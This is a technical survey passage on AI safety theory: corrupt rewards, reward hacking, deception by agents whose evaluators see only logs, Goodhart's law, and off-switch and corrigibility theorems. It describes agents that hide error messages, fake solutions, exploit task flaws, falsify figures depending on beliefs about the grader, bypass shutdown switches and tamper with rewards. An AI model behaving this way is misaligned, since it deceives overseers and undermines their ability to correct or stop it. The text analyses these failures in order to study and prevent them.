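The theorem by Plaut and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the full state. An agent that doesn't can fail like the imitator in the tiger problem, whose demonstrator could see the tiger. After the mentor opens the left door, the doors look the same in the next round, so the distance to the recorded state is zero and the agent opens the left door again without asking. If the tiger is now behind that door, the mentor would have opened the right one. These two actions have opposite results at a distance of zero, so no finite L can satisfy local generalisation.

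Using the belief as the state would avoid this if the mentor acted on the same belief as the agent. But that requires a correct model of the environment, which this agent lacks. The dimension would also be large, because a belief over 11 hidden states has ten free probabilities, which corresponds to the vacuous column for n = 10.

Cohen and Hutter's result covers partial observation, because their possible worlds can depend on the entire history. However, it guarantees only that the agent's value will be at least the mentor's in the limit, with no bound on how quickly this happens, and the calculation is intractable in general.

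*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a rate and simplifies the pessimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible. Suppose L is 100 and the agent expects 0.9 per step from its usual behaviour. A new plan that would otherwise earn 1 per step is worth trying only if its chance of leading to −100 forever is below 0.1%. When even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, to learn from what the mentors do.

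They prove that the agent's own choices never trigger a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it, and that the agent does at least nearly as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The second result compares the agent with mentors who start from the agent's own history, so an agent already in Hell would still satisfy it. Only the first result therefore protects against traps, and it covers only events that a short computer program can recognise. None of these papers bounds regret under partial observation in the stricter sense, where the agent and mentor start from the same point.

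The agent also depends heavily on its mentors for a long time. At step t, it hands control to them with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps, each period of mentor control lasts about 230 steps and the next begins on average about 100 steps after it ends, so the mentors are in control about 70% of the time. After a billion steps, they are in control about 26% of the time. The agent also relies on a universal prior over computable worlds, which no computer can calculate exactly.

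## Rewards given by an evaluator who sees only part

Most of the results so far take the reward as given and describe how well an agent can pursue it. In practice, rewards come from sensors, test programs or people, and any of these can be wrong. One learning agent in a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a boat that won. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted.

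### Corrupt rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes such cases with a corrupt reward MDP, which has two reward functions. The true reward Ṙ(s), between 0 and 1, measures what the designer wants. A corruption function C turns it into the observed reward R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s)), which is the only reward the agent receives. In the lagoon, the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. Regret measures how much true reward the agent loses.

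If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a household robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world these are the true rewards, and in another the true rewards are reversed. As in Heaven or Hell, the robot's losses in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it loses at least half a point per step in at least one of them. This robot can try both rooms as often as it likes, but that doesn't help because the two worlds produce the same observations. The general theorem is that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

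Limiting the corruption does not by itself prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues consider environments where only two states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. When 100 states could be corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 0.99 in true reward per step. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can lose just as much, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt.

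Their first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for example by asking someone in the kitchen about the shower. Suppose at most q states give the agent false reports. A majority vote then reveals a state's true reward if the agent can receive reports about it in more than 2q states. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. A single report is enough if the agent receives it somewhere known to be safe, such as the laboratory. Under these conditions, the average regret per step goes to zero. The proof assumes that false reports result from where the agent is when it receives them, so it doesn't cover a mistake that every source shares, as when a hundred people judge the shower from the same misleading photograph.

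The second remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra reports. The agent picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ and stays in the one it picks. If high rewards are common enough, at least (1 − δ)|S| of the |S| states pass the threshold. At most q of these are corrupt, so the agent gets a true reward of at least δ with probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

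average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

The bound is 0.06 with one corrupt state in 1,000 and 0.36 with one in 25. Both figures depend on good states being plentiful. In a small grid with one corrupt tile and four good ones, a quantilising agent with δ = 0.8 averaged a true reward of 0.77 per step, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. With a single good tile, the quantilising agent averaged 0.05.

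### An evaluator who reads only the log

Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the state is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where it is hidden from the evaluator instead of the agent. The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train many chatbots, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns a reward function from their choices.

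In their model, the evaluator sees only part of each run. From what they see, they form a belief about what happened, and they tend to prefer the run with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With enough comparisons it therefore learns, up to a constant, the rating

G_obs(ξ) = Σ_ξ′ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) G(ξ′)

where G is the true return, O(ξ) is the part of run ξ that the evaluator sees, and B is the evaluator's belief. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator.

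In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent suppresses the error message. The evaluator reads a log. If it shows only the drivers, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. The evaluator assigns probability h to a hidden failure, so they rate this log at 1 − 6h.

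| Chance that CUDA installs | After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Rating at h = 0.5 | Rating at h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

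When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent should try the installation and log any errors. An evaluator with h = 0.5 rewards hiding errors, but a more suspicious evaluator, with h above 5/6, rewards the right behaviour.

Even a suspicious evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour when CUDA installs only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, but an evaluator with h = 0.9 gives the highest rating to an agent that tries CUDA and logs the likely failure, because the logged failure proves that it hid nothing. No value of h makes stopping look best, because an agent that stops always produces the ambiguous log, while one that hides errors produces it 90% of the time and a visible success otherwise.

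Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the learned policy with the truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the learned policy's return by more on average, and rates it higher.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the learned policy's return by less on average, but its true return is lower. The agent has paid to make a good impression.

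They prove that if the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, and RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to the optimal one, the learned policy must show at least one of these failures. A policy's rating equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The learned policy has a higher rating but a lower true return than the optimal policy, so its average overestimate must be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

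The gap between rating and truth would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly. If they knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors, they would read every ambiguous log as a failure. With h = 1 and a 50% chance of success, they would rate this policy 3.0, which is its true return. But the model's evaluator keeps the same belief while training changes the agent.

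### Correcting for the evaluator's belief

If the learning system knows the evaluator's belief, it can look for a return function that explains their choices given what they saw. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return up to a constant, unless a return function that differs from it by more than a constant would lead to the same choices. Two return functions lead to the same choices if their difference has the same average under the evaluator's belief for every possible log.

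Their second example has no such ambiguity. The agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and may then try to add NumPy, a package worth another 5. A failed attempt costs 1. By default, NumPy reports only errors, so a log that mentions only Python could mean either that the agent stopped or that NumPy installed silently. If the evaluator gives a silent success a probability of 0.9, they rate this log at 5.5. Other logs show that a failed attempt is worth 1 less than stopping, and that Python followed by a failed attempt is worth 0, so stopping after Python must be worth 1. The equation 5.5 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x then gives x = 6, the correct value for a silent success.

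In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the ratings determine only the average value of the two successes. Instead of assigning 10 to each, a learning system could assign −90 to a success with error messages on and 110 to one with them off. Both assignments fit the feedback perfectly, but the second teaches the agent to hide errors. In four tests with simulated evaluators, standard RLHF always learned a suboptimal policy, while accounting for the evaluator's belief produced the optimal one three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three results to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous in that test too.

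Small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity. But nobody can write down a person's probabilities for every possible run of a complex system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with a list of features. Each run has each feature to some degree, the evaluator has a belief about those degrees, and the run's value is a weighted sum of its features.

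For the CUDA agent, the features could be installed drivers, installed CUDA, a logged failure and a hidden failure. A success then has the same value whether error messages were on or off, which removes the previous ambiguity. At h = 0.5, the evaluator rates the ambiguous log at −2. Solving −2 = 1 + 0.5v gives v = −6, the correct value of a hidden failure. In general, the feedback determines the return if every run's true features are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believes they have seen in various observations. This condition fails when h = 0, because an evaluator who never suspects a hidden failure gives no information about how bad it would be.

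The true list of features is also unknown. Lang and Forré prove that a different model can replace it if the model is flexible enough to represent every return function that the true one allows, and if the feedback still determines the return. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their theoretical paper does not test this. More flexibility makes the second condition harder to meet, because the feedback must determine more unknown values.

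Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that hand-specified belief models do not transfer to open-ended tasks. They add a monitor that checks the agent's whole run for deception, and a verifier that checks the monitor's claims. The verifier gives the monitor a score of c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no deception, and −c for anything else. The monitor tries to maximise this score, and the agent receives its usual rating minus λ times the score.

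If the verifier is perfect and the penalty is large enough, honest behaviour is the only equilibrium. For the CUDA agent with a 50% chance of success and h = 0.5, hiding errors raises the rating from 3.5 to 4.5 and leads to a hidden failure in half the runs. With c = 1, any λ above 2 makes hiding errors unprofitable. The theorem's condition is slightly stricter and requires λ above 3. The result still holds if the verifier makes mistakes, provided that its average score for any claim about any run is off by less than c/2 and the penalties still outweigh the gains from deception.

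Li and colleagues trained agents based on Gemma3-4B and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They report that their method mitigated deception in role-playing tasks 26.0% better than the strongest alternative, and that success without deception rose 39.8% on WebShop. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger agent. However, these models are small, and nobody can check the verifier's worst error over every possible run. The method also assumes that the monitor's record is complete. If an agent could act outside the record, it could hide errors as the CUDA agent could.

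### Why a proxy helps before it harms

A designer who cannot correct the reward can still limit how hard the agent optimises it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" describes a policy by its occupancy measure η, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, or η · R. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, which correspond to policies that don't randomise. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward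 is below 90°, the true return also rises at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between idling, solving a problem and faking a solution. The true reward is 1 for solving the problem and 0 for the other two actions. The proxy reward is 0 for idling, 0.9 for solving and 1 for faking. At first, the agent chooses each action equally often.

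| Stage of training | Idle | Solve | Fake | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Agent no longer idles | 0% | 47% | 53% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first, training replaces idling with both solving and faking, so the true reward rises along with the proxy. Once no idling is left, the proxy can rise only if faking replaces solving.

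Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy vector, ignoring any part that no policy can affect. In the example, θ is 65° and ‖R₁‖ is 0.78, so the threshold is 0.71. The proxy rises by 0.78 per unit of distance until the idling ends and by 0.07 afterwards, so training stops at the middle row.

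If the proxy reward rises more and more slowly with distance along the path, as it does in steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true reward, over all true rewards within the angle θ of the proxy. However, the rule often stops training too early. Here the agent ends up with 0.47, although always solving would earn 1. In experiments on grid worlds and randomly generated MDPs, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

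The guarantee also depends on θ. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 5° would set the threshold at 0.068, just below the gain of 0.071 from replacing solving with faking. Training would then continue until the agent only faked solutions.

### A bound from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as a language model before RLHF or a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

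In their traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. But a policy that optimises speed has the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast while other drivers wait indefinitely.

Their theorem limits how much true reward optimisation can cost:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

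Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The term χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1 measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure μ is from the base policy's, μ₀.

If the base policy in the previous example chooses each action equally often, the correlation r is 0.42, which equals the cosine of 65° because every action has equal weight. In general the correlation differs from the cosine because it gives more weight to actions the base policy takes often. When the agent has just stopped idling, χ² is 0.50 and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.07, while the actual gain is 0.14. The theorem allows a loss of 0.53 for always faking and a loss of 0.78 for always solving. Neither limit is informative, because no policy can lose more than the 0.33 it starts with. Like the stopping rule, the bound supports a modest improvement but cannot identify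 the best policy.

The theorem suggests penalising χ² during training. RLHF usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action instead, but small changes in action can add up to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

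| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

*True reward, where higher is better.*

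The χ² penalty did better than the usual penalty in every environment, though only slightly for RLHF. Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not normally measure.

Partial observation weakens this protection too. If the base policy never hides errors, the penalty rules out hiding them, because χ² is infinite for any policy that does, but the penalty is finite if the base policy sometimes hides errors. An evaluator who sees only logs would also have trouble estimating r, because they don't know the true reward of the runs they are rating.

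### Measured cases in language models

Much earlier work tested these ideas on simulations and toy problems. Researchers now measure reward hacking directly in language-model agents, whose evaluator is often a test program. An agent that finds the answer somewhere and uses it to pass the tests gets the full observed reward without solving the problem.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that models with access to tools exploited flaws in their tasks at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models, including OpenAI's o1, tried to change a task's constraints, especially on harder versions.

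Models may keep trying to exploit their environment even when they rarely succeed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models coding problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, for example by searching the project's history for the published fix, and mostly did so on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. On this view, the behaviour comes from corrupt rewards earlier in training and persists where it no longer earns reward.

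Second, the agent may now have beliefs about its evaluator. In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator has a belief about the agent, and training favours whatever behaviour the evaluator rewards based on that belief. The agent doesn't need to know that anyone is watching. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "evaluator modeling" for when systems adjust to signs of how someone will judge or use their output, such as signs that they are in training or in real use.

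*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this on two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early in its reinforcement learning and one from late. The researchers gave each version different beliefs about what the grader rewarded, then set tasks in which honesty conflicted with success. In one task, the model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report to succeed. The early version behaved much the same under either belief, while the late version's willingness to deceive depended heavily on which belief it held.

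For such an agent, the evaluator is part of the hidden state, and a policy that is honest under one belief about the evaluator may be dishonest under another. The rule that n clean runs put the failure rate below about 3/n therefore applies only when the agent has the same beliefs about its evaluator as it had during the tests.

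## The off switch: bounding disobedience under partial observation

A wrong reward does less harm if people can switch the agent off. But an agent that maximises a fixed reward usually earns no more reward once it is off, so it may have an incentive to disable the switch. The next section covers theorems about how common this incentive is. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

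Leaving an agent uncertain about what people want can make it corrigible, but this works less reliably when the human and the agent see different things. Another way is to reward obedience directly. A recent proof supports this for a single decision, but the guarantee becomes extremely weak over several steps.

### Why an uncertain agent defers

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an agent that could take some action worth U to a human. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the agent. The agent wants to maximise the human's utility and has three options:

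- act at once, bypassing the switch, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the agent off

Suppose the agent thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 2. If the agent waits, a rational human allows the action only when it is good, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting therefore gains 4 over the next best option. In general, the gain from waiting for a rational human is

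Δ = min{ Pr(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0] }

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision works like a sound in the tiger problem that the agent hears without a listening penalty, because the agent learns from it whether U is positive before the action happens.

The incentive shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 10, waiting gains 0.83 when the standard deviation is 10, but only 0.04 when it is 5.

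With so little to gain, even a small chance of human error can make the agent bypass the switch. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. If the agent were 95% sure that the action was good, it would wait only if e were below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. For normally distributed beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

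Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. If a random process such as lightning operated the switch, the slope would be zero and waiting could only lower the agent's expected utility. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

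In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, so making the agent as uncertain as possible is not a good design.

The result also assumes that the agent can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it has another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the agent's sources of information as well as on how well calibrated it is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the agent must already be trying to maximise a human's utility, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

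### When the human and the agent see different things

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the agent separate observations of a hidden state. The human is still rational, and the two still share the same payoff.

In the first example, an assistant has code meant to delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

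| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide from the version alone. They refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person then knows that every request concerns modern code, so they refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant now bypasses the switch half the time, although the two share the same payoff and the person makes no mistakes.

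Garber and colleagues prove that if one side's observations add nothing to what the other side knows, the better-informed side can make every decision. Their second example shows that giving the human more information doesn't always make the agent defer more. This time there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Payoff if the code runs | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
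| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person sees only the first digit of the version. The assistant's best plan is always to wait. The person refuses if the digit is 1, because approving would give an average payoff of −0.75, and approves if it is 2. The expected payoff is 6/6 = 1.

If the person sees the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and wait only with type B. The person refuses type B on version 1.0 and approves it on the other two. The expected payoff is 8/6, or 1.33, compared with 7/6, or 1.17, if the assistant now always waits. The extra digit lets them avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case. But if the assistant also asked about type A, the person could not refuse type B on version 1.0 without refusing type A too.

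Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send messages from a small set, can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single message changes the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again. In the first example, reporting the code type would raise the payoff to 2.

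The assistant has reasons to bypass the switch other than sending a signal. If the human ignores what a request implies about the code, giving that human more information can still make the assistant defer less, and it can also lower the payoff.

Bypassing the switch can be a problem even when it gives the human a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so designers may prefer an agent that defers more than the payoff alone would justify.

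### Five criteria and a claim of impossibility

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to guarantee deference whatever each side can see. The paper takes its definition of corrigibility from earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who listed five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
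3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Not everyone accepts the third criterion. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown the agent's primary goal, so that it has no reason to resist.

Nayebi first argues that no single reward function can meet all five criteria in every POMDP with the following features:

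- a shutdown action that leads to an absorbing state with a reward of 0 forever
- a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward
- catastrophic states that people consider bad but that give a positive reward

An agent that maximises its discounted reward avoids shutdown whenever it expects a positive return from continuing. Tampering can give it a higher return than honest work. With γ = 0.9 and genuine rewards of at most 1 per step, honest work has a return of at most 10, while tampering that yields 2.1 per step from the next step onwards has a return of 18.9. The agent will also go through a catastrophic state to reach a valuable resource behind it.

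The proof is narrower than the claim because it assumes a reward function with these faults, including a positive reward for catastrophe. It does not rule out a single reward function that favours accepting shutdown. Nayebi's own solution is a weighted sum of five objectives, which is itself a single reward. In the February 2026 version, Nayebi acknowledges this but argues that the sizes of the weights avoid the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its method can make any goal meet four of the five criteria, and it includes an extension for agents that the original agent creates.

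### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi's agent plays the partially observable off-switch game with one addition, which is that it can send the human messages. It has five objectives:

- **Deference (U₁)** is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- **Switch access (U₂)** is 0 if the agent's move leaves the expected chance that the switch works unchanged, and falls towards −1 as that chance changes.
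- **Truthfulness (U₃)** is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact (U₄)** is 0 if the move leaves a set of other measures unchanged, such as whether the power supply works, and falls towards −1 as they change. The agent estimates these changes from its belief.
- **Task reward (U₅)** is the ordinary usefulness of the outcome, between −B and B.

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight is positive and smaller than the one before. Decreasing weights are not enough to keep a large task reward from outweighing a small safety penalty, so Nayebi also requires gaps between them:

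- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If c is 0.01, for example, α₄ must be more than 200B times α₅.

The first gap ensures that waiting is always best. Even if everything else goes wrong, an agent that waits scores at least α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅. An agent that acts without approval or switches itself off scores at most −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. The difference is the safety margin

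Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

which is positive because of the first gap. The same reasoning gives a margin of Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ against lying and Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ against impact. The weight on switch access appears in none of the margins, because an agent that always waits never disables the switch.

Unlike the argument in the original off-switch game, this one does not require the human to be competent. That makes the guarantee stronger, but a car designed this way would wait for approval even from a toddler.

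In the first file-deletion example, Nayebi's agent would wait and truthfully report the code type, which gives the best possible payoff of 2. The agent can safely report the code type because it observes it directly. A claim about something hidden from the agent, such as the operating system version, could be false, and the truthfulness objective penalises an honest mistake as heavily as a lie.

### The bound for one step

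A real agent would have to learn these objectives and would not maximise them perfectly. Nayebi allows for two errors. The model error ε_model is the largest difference between the learned total and the true one in any situation. The control error ε_ctrl is how far the agent's expected total falls short of the best possible. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact is then at most

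(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Suppose the agent fails to wait with probability P. Waiting in those cases would raise its expected total by at least PΔ₁. If the agent's expected total is at most ε below the best possible, P is at most ε/Δ₁. The bound is the sum of this limit and the corresponding limits for lying and impact.

If the weights are 22, 12, 11, 10 and 0.1, and B and c are both 1, the margins are 11.8, 11.8 and 9.8. When both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 1.4%. These errors are small relative to the total score, which can reach about 33.

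The abstract describes the permitted error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. A learned measure of truthfulness could be accurate on average but badly wrong about one rare kind of message, and then the theorem would not apply.

An agent can also be corrigible without being useful. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent's action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything, so even a perfectly corrigible agent does harm. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is worth at least 0 on average.

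### The theorem for several steps

The longer version of the game has T steps, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of its five-part score. It may create other agents, which must inherit its objectives. A variable L, between 0 and 1, measures how much control people have gradually lost.

An action at one step can now affect the scores at all later steps. Nayebi limits this effect using the largest possible score per step,

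B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅

Changing one action can alter the discounted sum of all later scores by at most ε₀ = 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), measured from the step when the agent acts. The theorem requires each of the three margins to exceed ε₀, so that no later gain can make up for a violation now. It then gives three guarantees.

1. The probability of any failure during the T steps is at most

   p = ε_γ × C_Δ × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

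   where ε_γ = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ) and C_Δ = 1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀).

2. If no failure occurs, the probability that the control meter ever rises above a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)).

3. The net benefit, which is the discounted task reward minus what immediate shutdown would have given, is at least

   (g − B)K − p × (2B/(1 − γ) + (g − B)K)

   where K = 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), and g is the lowest expected task reward in any situation without a failure.

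The powers of 1/γ in the first guarantee come from discounting. A violation at step t reduces the agent's total score by γᵗ times as much as one at the start, so a given shortfall in the total allows a much higher probability of late violations than of early ones. Nayebi's February 2026 version leaves the theorem unchanged.

### What the numbers allow

The condition on the margins is very restrictive. Since c is at most 1, Δ₃ is less than α₄, so α₄ must exceed ε₀. The condition on Δ₂ then requires α₃ to exceed ε₀ as well, and α₂ is larger than α₃. The condition on Δ₁ requires α₁ to exceed 2ε₀. These four weights are all part of B_max, so B_max must exceed 5ε₀, which equals 10B_max γ/(1 − γ). This is possible only if

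γ < 1/11

A discount factor of 1/11 corresponds to an average run of 1.1 steps. The theorem therefore covers only agents that give very little weight to rewards after the current step. If the smallest impact penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, γ would have to be below 1/92.

Nayebi's appendix gives a looser limit of 1/3 for c = 1, because Nayebi considers raising each weight separately. But raising α₄ also forces the three larger weights up, which raises ε₀. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping cannot help once γ reaches 1/2, because it shrinks the margins too. If every score lies between −M and M, two actions can differ by at most 2M at the current step, while the discounted total of later scores can differ by up to 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M when γ ≥ 1/2.

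The bound on failure also grows very quickly with the number of steps. For ten steps, the factor in brackets is at least 2.6 billion when γ is within the permitted range, and about 1.1 billion at γ = 0.1, just outside it. The next table uses the same weights and errors as the one-step example, with γ = 0.05.

| Steps | Factor in brackets | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% |
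| 2 | 21 | 64% |
| 3 | 421 | 1,280% |
| 10 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | vacuous by a factor of 16 billion |

To limit the risk over ten steps to 1%, the combined error ε_γ would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Patient agents can have a real incentive to disobey under these objectives, so the restriction on γ only partly reflects a cautious proof. The deference score is 0 after shutdown, but an agent that stays on and keeps waiting for approval earns α₁ at every step. Suppose a person would switch the agent off if it asked now, but would approve every request from the next step onwards. Counting only deference, waiting now is worth α₁, while acting without approval once and then waiting at every later step is worth −α₁ + 99α₁ = 98α₁ at γ = 0.99, if the run has no end. The penalties for switch access and impact don't remove this incentive, because each is smaller than α₁ and applies only at the step when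 the agent bypasses the switch.

The limit on each step's score also excludes the kind of tampering that motivated the framework. In the impossibility argument, tampering yields more than twice the largest genuine reward. With the example weights, that would be more than 66 per step, but B_max is 55.1.

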